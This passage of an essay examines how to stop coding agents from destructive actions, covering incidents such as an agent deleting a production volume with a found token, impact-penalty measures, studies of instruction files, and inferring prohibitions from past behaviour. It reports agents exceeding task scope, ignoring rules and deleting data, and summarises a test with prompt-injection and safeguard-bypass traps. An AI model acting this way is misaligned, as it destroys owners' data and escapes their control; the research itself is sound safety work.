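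Requiring confirmation for a broad range of actions seems less disruptive than prohibiting them, because work can continue once someone approves. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But a person who has approved the previous thirteen requests is less likely to notice that the fourteenth involves a clinic.

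Broad prohibitions are not always burdensome, however. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but a deletion requested directly through its programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same delay to both. The resulting prohibition is very broad, since nobody may destroy any volume immediately, but its main drawback is that Railway must store deleted volumes for two days. Railway does not have to know which volumes matter. Where an action can be delayed or undone this easily, a company can be safe without specifying exactly when to prohibit it. The same approach helps the scheduling company less, because a clinic that cannot see its appointments on Monday morning has a problem even if they come back on Wednesday. It does not help with an email the agent has already sent.

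### "Do nothing irreversible"

The success of Railway's delay suggests that local prohibitions may be unnecessary, because one general rule against irreversible actions would cover Northgate, PocketOS and every other case.

The rule "Do nothing irreversible that nobody has requested" would have fitted the PocketOS case well. Ji and colleagues attribute that loss to an instruction that failed to enforce its limits, but nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the agent could have seen that without knowing what the volume held. But the September agent was deleting an old copy to replace it, which the job seemed to require, and the July agent was running a comparison. Neither would have had reason to think the rule applied unless it already knew about the junctions or about what Prisma does to a shadow database.

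The rule also forbids too much if taken strictly. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to make an omelette. It must break eggs, so a constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable would stop it. Another agent has to cross a room quickly, and there is a vase in the shortest path. Breaking the vase is as irreversible as breaking the eggs, but the agent can easily walk around it. Deleting the twenty-five databases that really were finished with was like breaking the eggs, because the engineer at the scheduling company wanted it done.

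Krakovna and colleagues therefore replace the ban with a price. At each step the agent receives

> reward for the task − β × *d*(current state; baseline state)

where *d* measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, and β sets how much this matters. A simple choice of *d* is unreachability, which is 0 if the agent can certainly get back to the baseline and 1 if it cannot. But it then charges the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability instead asks how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

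> *d* = (1/*N*) × the sum, over all *N* states *s*, of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

Here *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. In the simplest version, which ignores travel time, it is the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever reaching *y* from *x*.

Suppose the server holds only two databases, `test_northgate` and a worthless one named `test_scratch`. Each either exists or does not, so there are four possible states. The agent can delete a database but cannot recreate it. While both exist, it can reach all four states. Once it deletes one, it can reach only two, and once it deletes both, it can reach only one. With the untouched server as the baseline, the penalties before multiplying by β are:

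| What the agent has done | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted `test_scratch` | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deleted `test_northgate` | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deleted both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Deleted `test_northgate`, with a backup it can restore | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Relative reachability distinguishes one deletion from two, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but it assigns the same penalty to deleting Northgate's database as to deleting the worthless scratch database. If each deletion earns a reward of 1, deleting either database alone yields a net reward of 0.5 when β = 1 and −0.5 when β = 3. No value of β protects Northgate's database while still letting the agent remove the scratch one.

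If the agent deletes all twenty-six databases one at a time and the measure penalizes each deletion separately, each penalty is half the previous one, because fewer states remain to lose. If the agent deletes Northgate's database last, the penalty for that deletion is about one 67-millionth. The arithmetic is correct, but the number of states lost is a poor measure of what people care about.

Turner and colleagues' related measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces the list of states with a set of goals. It measures how much the agent's action changes the best score the agent could still achieve on each goal. The penalty is the average size of these changes, counting increases as well as decreases. This is attractive because the goals can be arbitrary, so nobody has to list what matters. But to make Northgate's database count for more than a scratch database, somebody who knew about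 the clinic would have to add goals that depend more heavily on Northgate's database, such as keeping the clinic's calendar available.

### Where the local facts return

Impact measures still require local facts in their definitions, including the definition of the baseline. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anyone else from changing that state. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it. At the scheduling company, such an agent might block a colleague's legitimate clean-up.

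If the agent instead compares the world with what would have happened had it done nothing, it may undo its own work. After earning its reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken without its help. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with skipping only that action, and then to run both versions forward to catch delayed effects. In their tests on small grid worlds, this baseline combined with relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in both examples. But running events forward takes knowledge too. If an agent changes a password on Saturday and the clinic's software tries to connect on Monday, the agent can foresee the damage only if it knows that the clinic will connect.

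Reversibility also depends on backups, and people can be wrong about those for a long time. Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups along with the data, and restored a copy that was three months old. Thirty hours after the loss, Railway had not said whether it could recover anything more. It kept separate copies elsewhere for disasters, and the way the deletion worked had only made the user's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the data came back within about half an hour once the two were in touch. So the action that Crane's agent called the most irreversible possible was reversible, though neither Crane nor the agent knew it. By contrast, the September deletion could not be undone in the usual way. Developers often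 rely on Git to restore deleted files, but the script had also damaged the folder that held the project's history, and the owner had no current copy on another machine.

Finally, someone has to decide whose options count. Both measures are based on what the agent could still achieve if it acted as well as possible. The agent can't use a backup that only Railway's staff can restore, so on this definition the deletion is permanent. The measures can also understate harm, which is worse. An agent that can restore a database within a week loses almost nothing by deleting it, even though the clinic loses a week of appointments. The measures could be based on the clinic's options instead, but someone would first have to find out that the clinic exists. Krakovna and colleagues do not present their method as a complete solution, and their agents operated in worlds small enough for a computer to go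 through every state, whereas no one has a list of every possible state of a company's servers.

### How newcomers manage without a list

An experienced engineer can do useful work in their first week at a company without receiving a list of everything forbidden. One objection is that such a list must therefore be unnecessary, and that a capable enough agent should also manage without it.

Experience does cover many local prohibitions. An engineer who has used Windows for years would probably check a copied folder for junctions before deleting it, and one who knows Prisma would not point it at the live database. This kind of knowledge applies across companies, and agents can acquire it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker hired to carry boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The worker walks round the vase even though the contract does not mention it, because law, custom and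 ordinary decency guide people where a contract is silent. They argue that a robot rewarded for moving boxes has nothing comparable to guide it. That contrast has weakened since 2019, as language models have learned a great deal about what employers expect. The agents in July and September both stopped to tell the owner what they had done, although Abdelwahab says that agents tend to keep going after a mistake.

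General experience would not have revealed who used `test_northgate`. A newcomer would have had to learn that from somebody, perhaps when the name came up over lunch or on a support call. A colleague looking over the newcomer's list of databases might also have said "not that one", and a newcomer who noticed a clinic's name among the test databases could have asked about it. Asking depends on noticing that something is odd or dangerous, which agents seem to do poorly. Ji and colleagues found that describing an operation as affecting a shared or production system barely reduced the agents' readiness to act. Working from a list of permitted actions or asking first could make up for some of this.

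Newcomers also do less damage while they learn, because many companies give them limited access at first and have someone review their work. In *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots*, Ferreira writes about a different loss and remarks that a junior system administrator would not have understood what the existence of a second website meant either. This is one journalist's opinion, but it points to a weakness in the objection, since inexperienced people lack the local facts too. Experienced people make the same mistakes. GitLab lost production data in 2017 because one of its own engineers ran a deletion on the wrong server, and Ji and colleagues used that loss as a model for some of their tasks.

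Newcomers can work without a complete list of prohibitions because colleagues tell them the local facts gradually, usually when they matter. An agent that starts afresh with each task can't build up this knowledge over time, but someone who has worked there long enough to learn these facts can record them in an instruction file for it.

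## What developers write in instruction files, and what agents do with it

Most instruction files explain how to build and test the software. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 open-source repositories that already used coding agents, then classified a random sample of 332 by hand. Of the sampled files, 75.9% covered testing and 68.1% covered architecture, but only 14.8% covered security.

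Even the security content would rarely have helped Northgate, because much of it concerns the code an agent writes rather than what the agent may do to a running system. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*, Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) gathered 12,110 rule files for the code editor Cursor and closely read a sample of 65 Cursor files. Security guidance made up about 4.4% of the passages they classified. Typical entries are "validate all input data" and advice on preventing SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a program through its input, and an agent could follow all of this advice while deleting a clinic's records.

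### How many of the rules are prohibitions

Most projects with instruction files prohibit something, but prohibitions are a small part of what they write. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories, then used language models to classify the statements in these files. In a weighted sample of 992 repositories, 77.8% had at least one prohibition, and prohibitions made up on average 15.8% of a repository's directives, which range from strict rules to permissions. The count does not separate minor prohibitions, such as a ban on trivial tests, from serious ones, such as a ban on deleting customer data. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because Zarzycki checked only 60 statements by hand and the models agreed with one another much better than with that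 check.

Developers give no reason for 74.0% of the directives, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. This makes it harder to recognise a ban that is no longer needed, like the one on the `appointments_export` folder.

### When developers change the rules

Estimates of how often developers edit these files vary widely, largely because researchers studied different kinds of project. Developers had edited 81.8% of the instruction sets in Zarzycki's census of popular repositories, and between 59% and 67% of the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected, depending on the agent. 67.3% of the Cursor files had never changed, but most of those came from small projects with a single contributor. Companies may be closer to the Cursor projects. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a count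 of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after being added.

When developers edit instruction files, they mostly add to them. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,310 rules and 1,540 rule changes in 83 projects, and surveyed 99 developers. Of the developers surveyed, 77 said they change rules to correct the AI's errors, and 48 said they add rules only when it makes mistakes. But in the projects' histories, corrections account for just 6.35% of the changes that the researchers classified by reason. Most of these corrections add a new rule, typically a prohibition.

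This habit works well for frequent mistakes that do little damage. A developer who sees an agent run the wrong test command loses a few minutes and can forbid the command the same afternoon. The habit would not have saved Northgate's appointments, because the first mistake destroyed them.

Cai and colleagues also found that developers rarely changed security rules, and that 13 of the 21 changes they did make were deletions. This fits the earlier suggestion that rules become more permissive over time, although 21 changes are too few to establish it.

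### Whether agents obey

Agents usually follow a plain written instruction, even when the surrounding code does something different. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) had agents extend programs whose six endpoints (the addresses where a program answers requests) all formatted data the same way. The researchers wanted the added code to use a different format. Without guidance, the agents used the new format in none of 60 trials. With a written rule, they used it and produced working code in 59 of 60.

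In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions to find out what makes an agent forget a rule. Nearly all the sessions included a rule that every new or modified function must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never wrote this comment unprompted, so its presence showed that they had followed the rule. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect on compliance.

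Compliance did seem to fall as the agent wrote more code, with the odds dropping by about 5.6% for each additional function in a session. At a constant rate, odds of nine to one would drop to just under four to one after fifteen more functions. The actual decline was uneven, and McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. The result also may not apply to prohibitions, because an agent breaks this rule by leaving something out rather than by doing something forbidden. If it does apply, the risk is greatest late in a long session, which is often when an agent cleans up.

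Cai and colleagues also found some evidence in ordinary projects. They compared up to five commits before each of 160 rule changes with up to five after it, and average compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. The comparison covers only rules that a simple script could check in principle, and a language model judged the commits. The developers who wrote a rule may also have changed their own habits at the same time.

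Few researchers have tested rules that protect something valuable. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) turned off four agents' permission prompts and gave them small programming jobs with no instruction file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of the same length. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. Three of the agents also faced four traps. In one, an expired credential lay beside a more powerful token and a destructive administrator command, much as at PocketOS. The others were a forbidden way around a refused request, a malicious instruction in material the agent had to read, and advice to install an invented software package. For every trap except the package, Dhuri could place a gate, a simple filter with no model, to block and log forbidden requests.

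In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to cross a boundary only five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, a difference too small to mean anything. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate stopped them all. Because of an error in the script, agents facing these three traps always ran behind the gate, with or without the rules file, so the experiment cannot show what the file would have achieved without the gate. A smaller result suggests the file may have helped. OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the rules file, and the token reached the service in none of the five runs with the file.

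The rules file had a clearer effect on Codex's ordinary work. One line called for idempotency keys, which keep a program from acting twice on a repeated request, and another told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. The tasks did not mention such keys, so the two rules conflicted, which Dhuri had not planned. The other three agents followed the task, but Codex added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

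### Prohibitions compared with positive instructions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Guardrails Beat Guidance* that developers should prefer prohibitions to positive instructions. They gave Claude Code 18 rules and removed them one at a time, using 35 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. The share of tasks solved fell by more than five percentage points when they removed any of three prohibitions, which were against refactoring unrelated code, installing new dependencies and modifying unrelated files. It rose by more than five points when they removed any of four positive instructions, such as following the existing code style. Removing any of the other eleven rules made little difference.

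The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Five of the 18 rules were prohibitions; three of these helped, and two had no clear effect. The significance test (*p* = 0.029) covers only the seven rules that passed the five-point threshold, and the pattern disappears at a threshold of ten points. In another test, the researchers applied each rule alone to 17 tasks that the agent normally solved. The ban on new dependencies, one of the three helpful rules, was among the most harmful in this test, with four failures compared with about two expected by chance.

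Zhang and colleagues also measured only whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it obeyed the rule. A ban on refactoring may help simply because it keeps the agent's changes small. The result does not show that an agent would obey "never delete `test_northgate`" more reliably than "ask the support team before deleting a database".

In the code-generation experiments in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), however, models appeared to follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". The suggested reason is that a ban requires a model to suppress its habitual way of doing a common task. Compliance was above 99% when a rule matched the model's habits and 9.3 percentage points lower when it did not. Prohibitions could still be more useful than positive instructions, as the earlier finding suggests, even if they are harder to follow.

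### Whether the files help at all

Researchers also disagree about whether instruction files improve an agent's work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen et al., 2026) casts doubt on the benefit, although later papers summarise its results differently. McMillan writes that the files it tested tended to reduce task success and raised costs by over 20%. Cai and colleagues write that it found no improvement from automatically generated files and a marginal gain from human-written ones. On either account, the benefit was small at best. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) detected no gain in correctness on three Python repositories, but could not rule out one smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points.

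Other results are more favourable. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite work by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files reduced both running time and how much text agents produced. Zhang and colleagues tested seven kinds of rule file, and each raised the share of tasks that agents solved by between 6.9 and 13.8 percentage points compared with having no rule file.

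These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison on 58 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the agent sometimes solved them and sometimes did not. The largest gain was eight more tasks solved. If rules make no difference to the other 442, the gain across the whole benchmark is 1.6 points, far too small for Khatri's experiment to detect. Randomly chosen rules also did as well as carefully written ones, so the improvement may depend little on the rules' content.

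Task success is the wrong measure for deciding whether to write down the rule about Northgate. If the engineer's request were a benchmark task, its test would probably check that the old test databases were gone, and an agent that deleted all twenty-six would pass. An instruction file that raised costs by 20% and fixed no extra bugs would still be worthwhile if one line in it reliably kept the agent away from that database. The disagreement about usefulness matters more for the rest of the file, such as the project overview, which must improve ordinary work to justify its cost.

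### Outdated rules

Obeying an instruction file becomes a problem when a rule in it is out of date. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and the existing code consistently used another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages where every module used `logging`. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. In half of the runs, the user's own instruction file contained a sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code whenever it conflicted with the documentation. Without that sentence, the agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices between conventions (90.1%). With it, they followed the code in 91.4% of choices.

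Without the extra sentence, Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute this to how models learn to rank their inputs. The harness presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. AI developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent.

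Simple errors in these files seem to be uncommon. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about file and folder locations from 3,346 projects and estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which are written for people. Xu and Wu cite a finding that 23.0% of 356 repositories had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. The two results are compatible because a repository is included in the 23.0% even if only one of its references is wrong.

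Rules did worse than descriptions. Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, such as a ban on using server code in the part that runs in a visitor's browser. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. Such rules often describe an architecture that the team wants but doesn't have.

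This limits the fix that Xu and Wu propose. When the file and the code disagreed in their projects, the file was always the outdated one, so following the code was right. But if a team has just banned a practice that its old code still uses, an agent told to trust the code may keep using it. As part of the fix, they also ask the agent to report every inconsistency it finds, which is useful in both situations because a person can then decide whether the file or the code is wrong.

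An agent can't catch every outdated line by checking the code, either. Suppose the scheduling company's instruction file had included "Databases whose names begin with `test_` are safe to delete." That would have been true until Northgate signed its contract, but nothing in the repository changed that day. Following an outdated permission like this one can destroy a clinic's records, which is much worse than the delay an outdated ban usually causes.

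### Ignored rules and missing rules

When an agent does damage, the owner may have forbidden the action or may never have thought of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest demonstrate an attack or point out a weakness. In 56 of the 290, the agent failed to follow an instruction from the user. It ignored the instruction in 38 reports and had lost it in 28, usually because the harness had shortened a long conversation. Some reports involve both. One agent wrote afterwards that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" when it concentrates on a problem. A more obedient model might have helped in that case, but it would not help when the instruction is no longer in the model's context.

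The 56 reports give only a rough count of broken prohibitions. Some involve positive instructions, such as always putting quotation marks around file paths. The count may also leave out some limits that users set in the request itself. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. Zhong and colleagues list this among 50 cases of agents exceeding the scope of their task.

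In other reports, a missing rule is the better explanation. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder, because that character is also shorthand for the folder's location. Hardly anyone would think to write a rule against that. A missing rule partly explains the PocketOS case, since the rule its agent quoted covered only git commands.

Zhong and colleagues do not separately count cases in which no rule existed. Subtracting 56 from 290 would not give that number, because many of the other reports concern flaws in the harness. Public reports probably understate such cases, because people have more reason to complain when an agent breaks an explicit "never" than when it does something they forgot to forbid. The researchers also excluded reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. That might have ruled out the loss of Northgate's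 appointments, because the engineer did ask the agent to delete the old test databases.

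## What past behaviour can and cannot show about what is forbidden

People often follow unwritten rules, which an agent might try to infer from their past behaviour. Everyone on the support team left `test_northgate` alone, but nobody had deleted the other twenty-five test databases either, and the engineer wanted those gone. A prohibition concerns what people would refuse to do even if they had a reason to do it, and records of what they did are not enough to establish that.

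The agent in the invented case took a year without structural changes to the databases as a sign that nobody needed them. A team taking care not to disturb a clinic's live data would also have left the structure unchanged.

### An untouched folder

In another invented example, the scheduling company's repository has a folder called `legacy_billing` that none of the last 300 commits changed. The folder may be off limits, perhaps because an outside accountant's software reads it every month. It may also have gone unchanged because the code is finished and works, or because nobody was interested enough to improve it.

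Before looking at the history, an observer gives the folder a 5% chance of being off limits. If it is, and everyone obeys, all 300 commits will certainly leave it alone. If it is not, suppose that each commit has a 0.5% chance of editing it, independently of the others. The chance that all 300 miss it is then

> 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

Bayes' rule weighs the two explanations by how well each predicts the silence:

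> P(off limits, given the silence) = (0.05 × 1) ÷ (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.22) ≈ 0.19

The answer depends heavily on how often people would edit the folder if they were free to:

| Share of commits that would edit an allowed folder | Chance that 300 commits all miss it | Chance that the folder is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.74 | under 7% |
| 0.5% | 0.22 | 19% |
| 2% | 0.002 | 96% |

If developers would normally edit a folder every week, a lack of edits is strong evidence that editing it is forbidden. The evidence is weak for folders they would rarely touch anyway. Unfortunately, an agent is more likely to need help with those folders, because busy ones usually have plenty of recent history to learn from.

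A longer history does not always help. Suppose the observer starts with a 5% chance that the folder is off limits, a 30% chance that its code is finished and will never need to change, and a 65% chance that it is an ordinary folder that 0.5% of commits would edit. In either of the first two cases, no commit would edit the folder. After 300 commits with no edits to it, the chance that it is off limits is only about 10%. Even an endless history without edits could not raise that chance above about 14%, because finished code would still be six times as likely.

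### Detours

Avoiding an action is much better evidence that it is forbidden when people had a reason to take it. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turn this idea into a method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behaviour. Scobee and Sastry instead take the goal as known and look for the restrictions that would explain why people pursued it indirectly.

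They assume that people usually choose good routes but sometimes choose worse ones. With no restrictions, the probability of a route ξ is

> P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) ÷ Z

where *R*(ξ) is the total reward the route earns and *Z* is the sum of e^R over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A ban removes some routes, so *Z* shrinks and every remaining route becomes more probable. The constraints that best explain a set of observed routes *D* are therefore

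> *C*\* = the set *C* that maximises P(routes that *C* rules out), provided that *C* rules out no route in *D*

The method searches for the ban that would have prevented the most behaviour we would expect without it, while still allowing everything that anyone did.

Suppose an engineer can fix a bug by editing one file in `legacy_billing` or four files elsewhere, and the reward is minus the number of files edited. Without a ban on the folder, the engineer would choose the longer fix with probability e⁻⁴ ÷ (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or about 5%. With a ban, the longer fix is the only option. If we start with a 5% prior that the folder is off limits, seeing the engineer choose the longer fix once raises that probability to 53%, and seeing it a second time raises it to 96%. Even one such choice is better evidence of a ban than 300 commits that had no reason to edit the folder.

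In a toy example, Scobee and Sastry simulated travellers crossing a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The travellers preferred short routes, and some squares and moves were forbidden. From 100 journeys, the method recovered several of the restrictions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Travellers heading right would not have made that move even if it were allowed, so its absence gave little evidence of a ban. Similarly, if no task leads to `legacy_billing`, a lack of visits is little evidence that it is forbidden.

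The method also has to avoid forbidding too much. If it can ban any combination of squares and moves, the highest-scoring answer is always to forbid everything that nobody did. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would barely improve the fit. In a test with 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the method identified the obstacle but also wrongly marked three squares.

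Inferring what is forbidden from past behaviour is harder in software, because an observer has to know what the engineers were trying to achieve and what else they could have done. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that these methods usually take the reward as known, since otherwise many combinations of goals and constraints would explain the same behaviour. An observer can reasonably assume that a walker wants to minimise distance, but the number of files edited is a crude measure of what an engineer wants. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, compare what each agent did with other plans for reaching the same goal, drawn from a library that every agent shares, but no company has a library of all the ways to fix its bugs. Most of the research has been on physical movement,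 and *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) still uses a quadcopter and a swimmer as its examples.

### How people left things

An agent with no record of people's past behaviour may still be able to see the results of that behaviour. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that people have arranged the places they live and work in to suit themselves, so the arrangement is evidence of what they want. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she took care not to break it.

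The method considers every past that could have led to the state *s*₀ in which the robot finds the room:

> p(*s*₀ given θ) = the sum of p(τ given θ) over all pasts τ that end in *s*₀

Here θ is a list of weights for what Alice might care about, such as broken vases, carpets and particular doors. The robot chooses the θ that makes *s*₀ most probable, then balances it against the instructions it received. In the test, it gave broken vases a negative weight and walked around the vase. It also gave carpets a slight positive weight, only because most paths to Alice's door crossed one.

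This approach can permit irreversible actions that people want, while relative reachability tends to discourage them. In another room, Alice keeps a toy train running on irreplaceable batteries. Relative reachability treats using up a battery as damage. Shah and colleagues' robot sees that one of the two batteries has been used up and the train is still running, infers that Alice wants it to run, and gives it the other battery.

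The method fails when the vase is far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot then cannot tell from the intact vase whether she values it, and breaks it on the way to its own goal. When the researchers made the robot unsure where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because some of the possible starting points would have led her past it.

At the scheduling company, a clean-up would be the equivalent of walking past the vase. Suppose engineers had reviewed the test databases every quarter and removed four out of five of the unneeded ones each time. An unneeded database would have less than a 1% chance of surviving three clean-ups, so the survival of `test_northgate` would have been a good reason to leave it alone. But if nobody had ever cleaned up, all twenty-six databases would have survived regardless of their value. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), a follow-up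 to this work, gives a similar example of a robot that cannot tell how clean Bob wants his room if it is messy because Bob is too busy to clean it.

The robot also has to know how its world works. Shah and colleagues gave it the rules of each small world and a list of features that might matter, assumptions they call unrealistic. An agent that does not know whether a nightly program deletes abandoned databases cannot tell whether a database's survival is evidence that someone wants it kept.

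### Bans, costs and habits

A detour can have more than one explanation. Liu and colleagues describe a traveller who can earn 10 by a short route through a certain place or 9 by a longer route that avoids it, and who always takes the longer route. The place may be off limits, or passing through it may carry a penalty of, for example, 1.5, which would reduce the value of the short route to 8.5. Both explanations fit every journey, but they lead to different choices if the value of the longer route falls to 8. A traveller who faces a ban would still take the longer route, while one who was avoiding the penalty would switch to the short one.

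An agent can misread why engineers avoid the `legacy_billing` folder in two ways, with different consequences. If they avoid it because its tests take an hour, an agent that infers a ban will waste effort on detours and refuse some reasonable requests. If the folder is off limits and the agent infers only that editing it is inconvenient, it will stay out until the alternative becomes inconvenient enough, and then edit the folder.

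Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a more general objection. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, where

> *p*(*R*) = π

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner (a way of turning goals into actions). For example, an engineer who never edits `legacy_billing` may want to protect it and act sensibly, may have no view about it and act from habit, or may want to wreck it but plan so badly that they always do the opposite.

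Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of what they appear to want and consistently chooses the actions that serve those wants worst. This description predicts the same behaviour as the ordinary one and is hardly any longer. More observations of the same person do not help either, because the argument already assumes that the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly. To infer what the person wants, the observer has to assume something about how people's wants relate to their actions.

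Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree. We can safely assume that most engineers are fairly competent and do not want to destroy their employer's billing code. That rules out absurd explanations of their behaviour, but a competent engineer may still avoid a folder because of a ban, a slow test or a habit picked up from a colleague. More precise assumptions exist, but *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications. The same ambiguity affects any system that infers norms from a repository, as He and colleagues' RepoNorm partly does, or that learns a policy from logs of agents' past actions.

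Robotics researchers can reduce the ambiguity by choosing what to observe. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that picks start and goal positions so that the expert's next demonstration will reveal more about constraints that are still uncertain. Similarly, an agent could ask an engineer how to make a change that would most obviously go in `legacy_billing`, though asking whether the folder is off limits would be simpler.

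### Mistakes, speed and access

Everything so far has assumed that people obeyed the rules, but repositories contain plenty of mistakes. Scobee and Sastry's method accepts a constraint only if every observed route respects it, so one accidental edit to `legacy_billing` would rule out a ban on editing it, however many detours came afterwards. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method has the same weakness. Their extended version compares how often agents avoided an action with how often they took it, and keeps the prohibition if the ratio is above a chosen threshold. Twenty detours and one edit would keep the ban at a threshold of ten but not at thirty. This version also treats any action that nobody has taken, such as editing an untouched folder, as potentially prohibited, even without detours as evidence.

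*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) handles mistakes better by treating violations as unlikely instead of impossible. But its learners assume that everyone they observe knows the norms with certainty, which is untrue of new employees and of other agents that are guessing at the norms.

Records of human behaviour also reflect what people were able to do. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. In their simulations, some errors about the available options did no harm on average, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

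Lack of access causes the same confusion at a company. If most engineers have no password for the production database, the fact that they never change the database doesn't show what they think is permitted. There may also be no written rule against changing it, because the missing password made one unnecessary. An agent that finds a more powerful credential, as the one at PocketOS did, then has neither a rule to follow nor any record of people choosing not to make changes they could have made.

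Past behaviour also reflects how fast people work. Engineers may restart a shared test server twice a day without bothering anyone, so restarting looks harmless in the logs. But an agent that restarts it after every failed attempt might do so forty times an hour, and the logs show no limit because people never needed one. Conversely, engineers may never have reformatted the whole codebase because it would have taken weeks by hand, and an agent should not mistake the absence of reformatting for a prohibition.

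*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an idealised version of constraint inference. If an expert drives through a forest without hitting a tree, the method recovers the larger region in which the car could no longer avoid a tree, rather than the positions of the trees. That region depends on the car, so a lorry with worse brakes could stay outside it and still crash. Similarly, an engineer whose laptop is backed up every night can delete files freely, but an agent that copies the habit on a machine without backups may lose files permanently.

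### Records of somebody saying no

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* reviews methods for finding norms and distinguishes descriptive norms, which emerge from how agents behave, from injunctive norms, which others explicitly reinforce. Most of the problems so far come from trying to infer prohibitions from descriptive evidence. Companies also keep records of people's objections, which are more useful.

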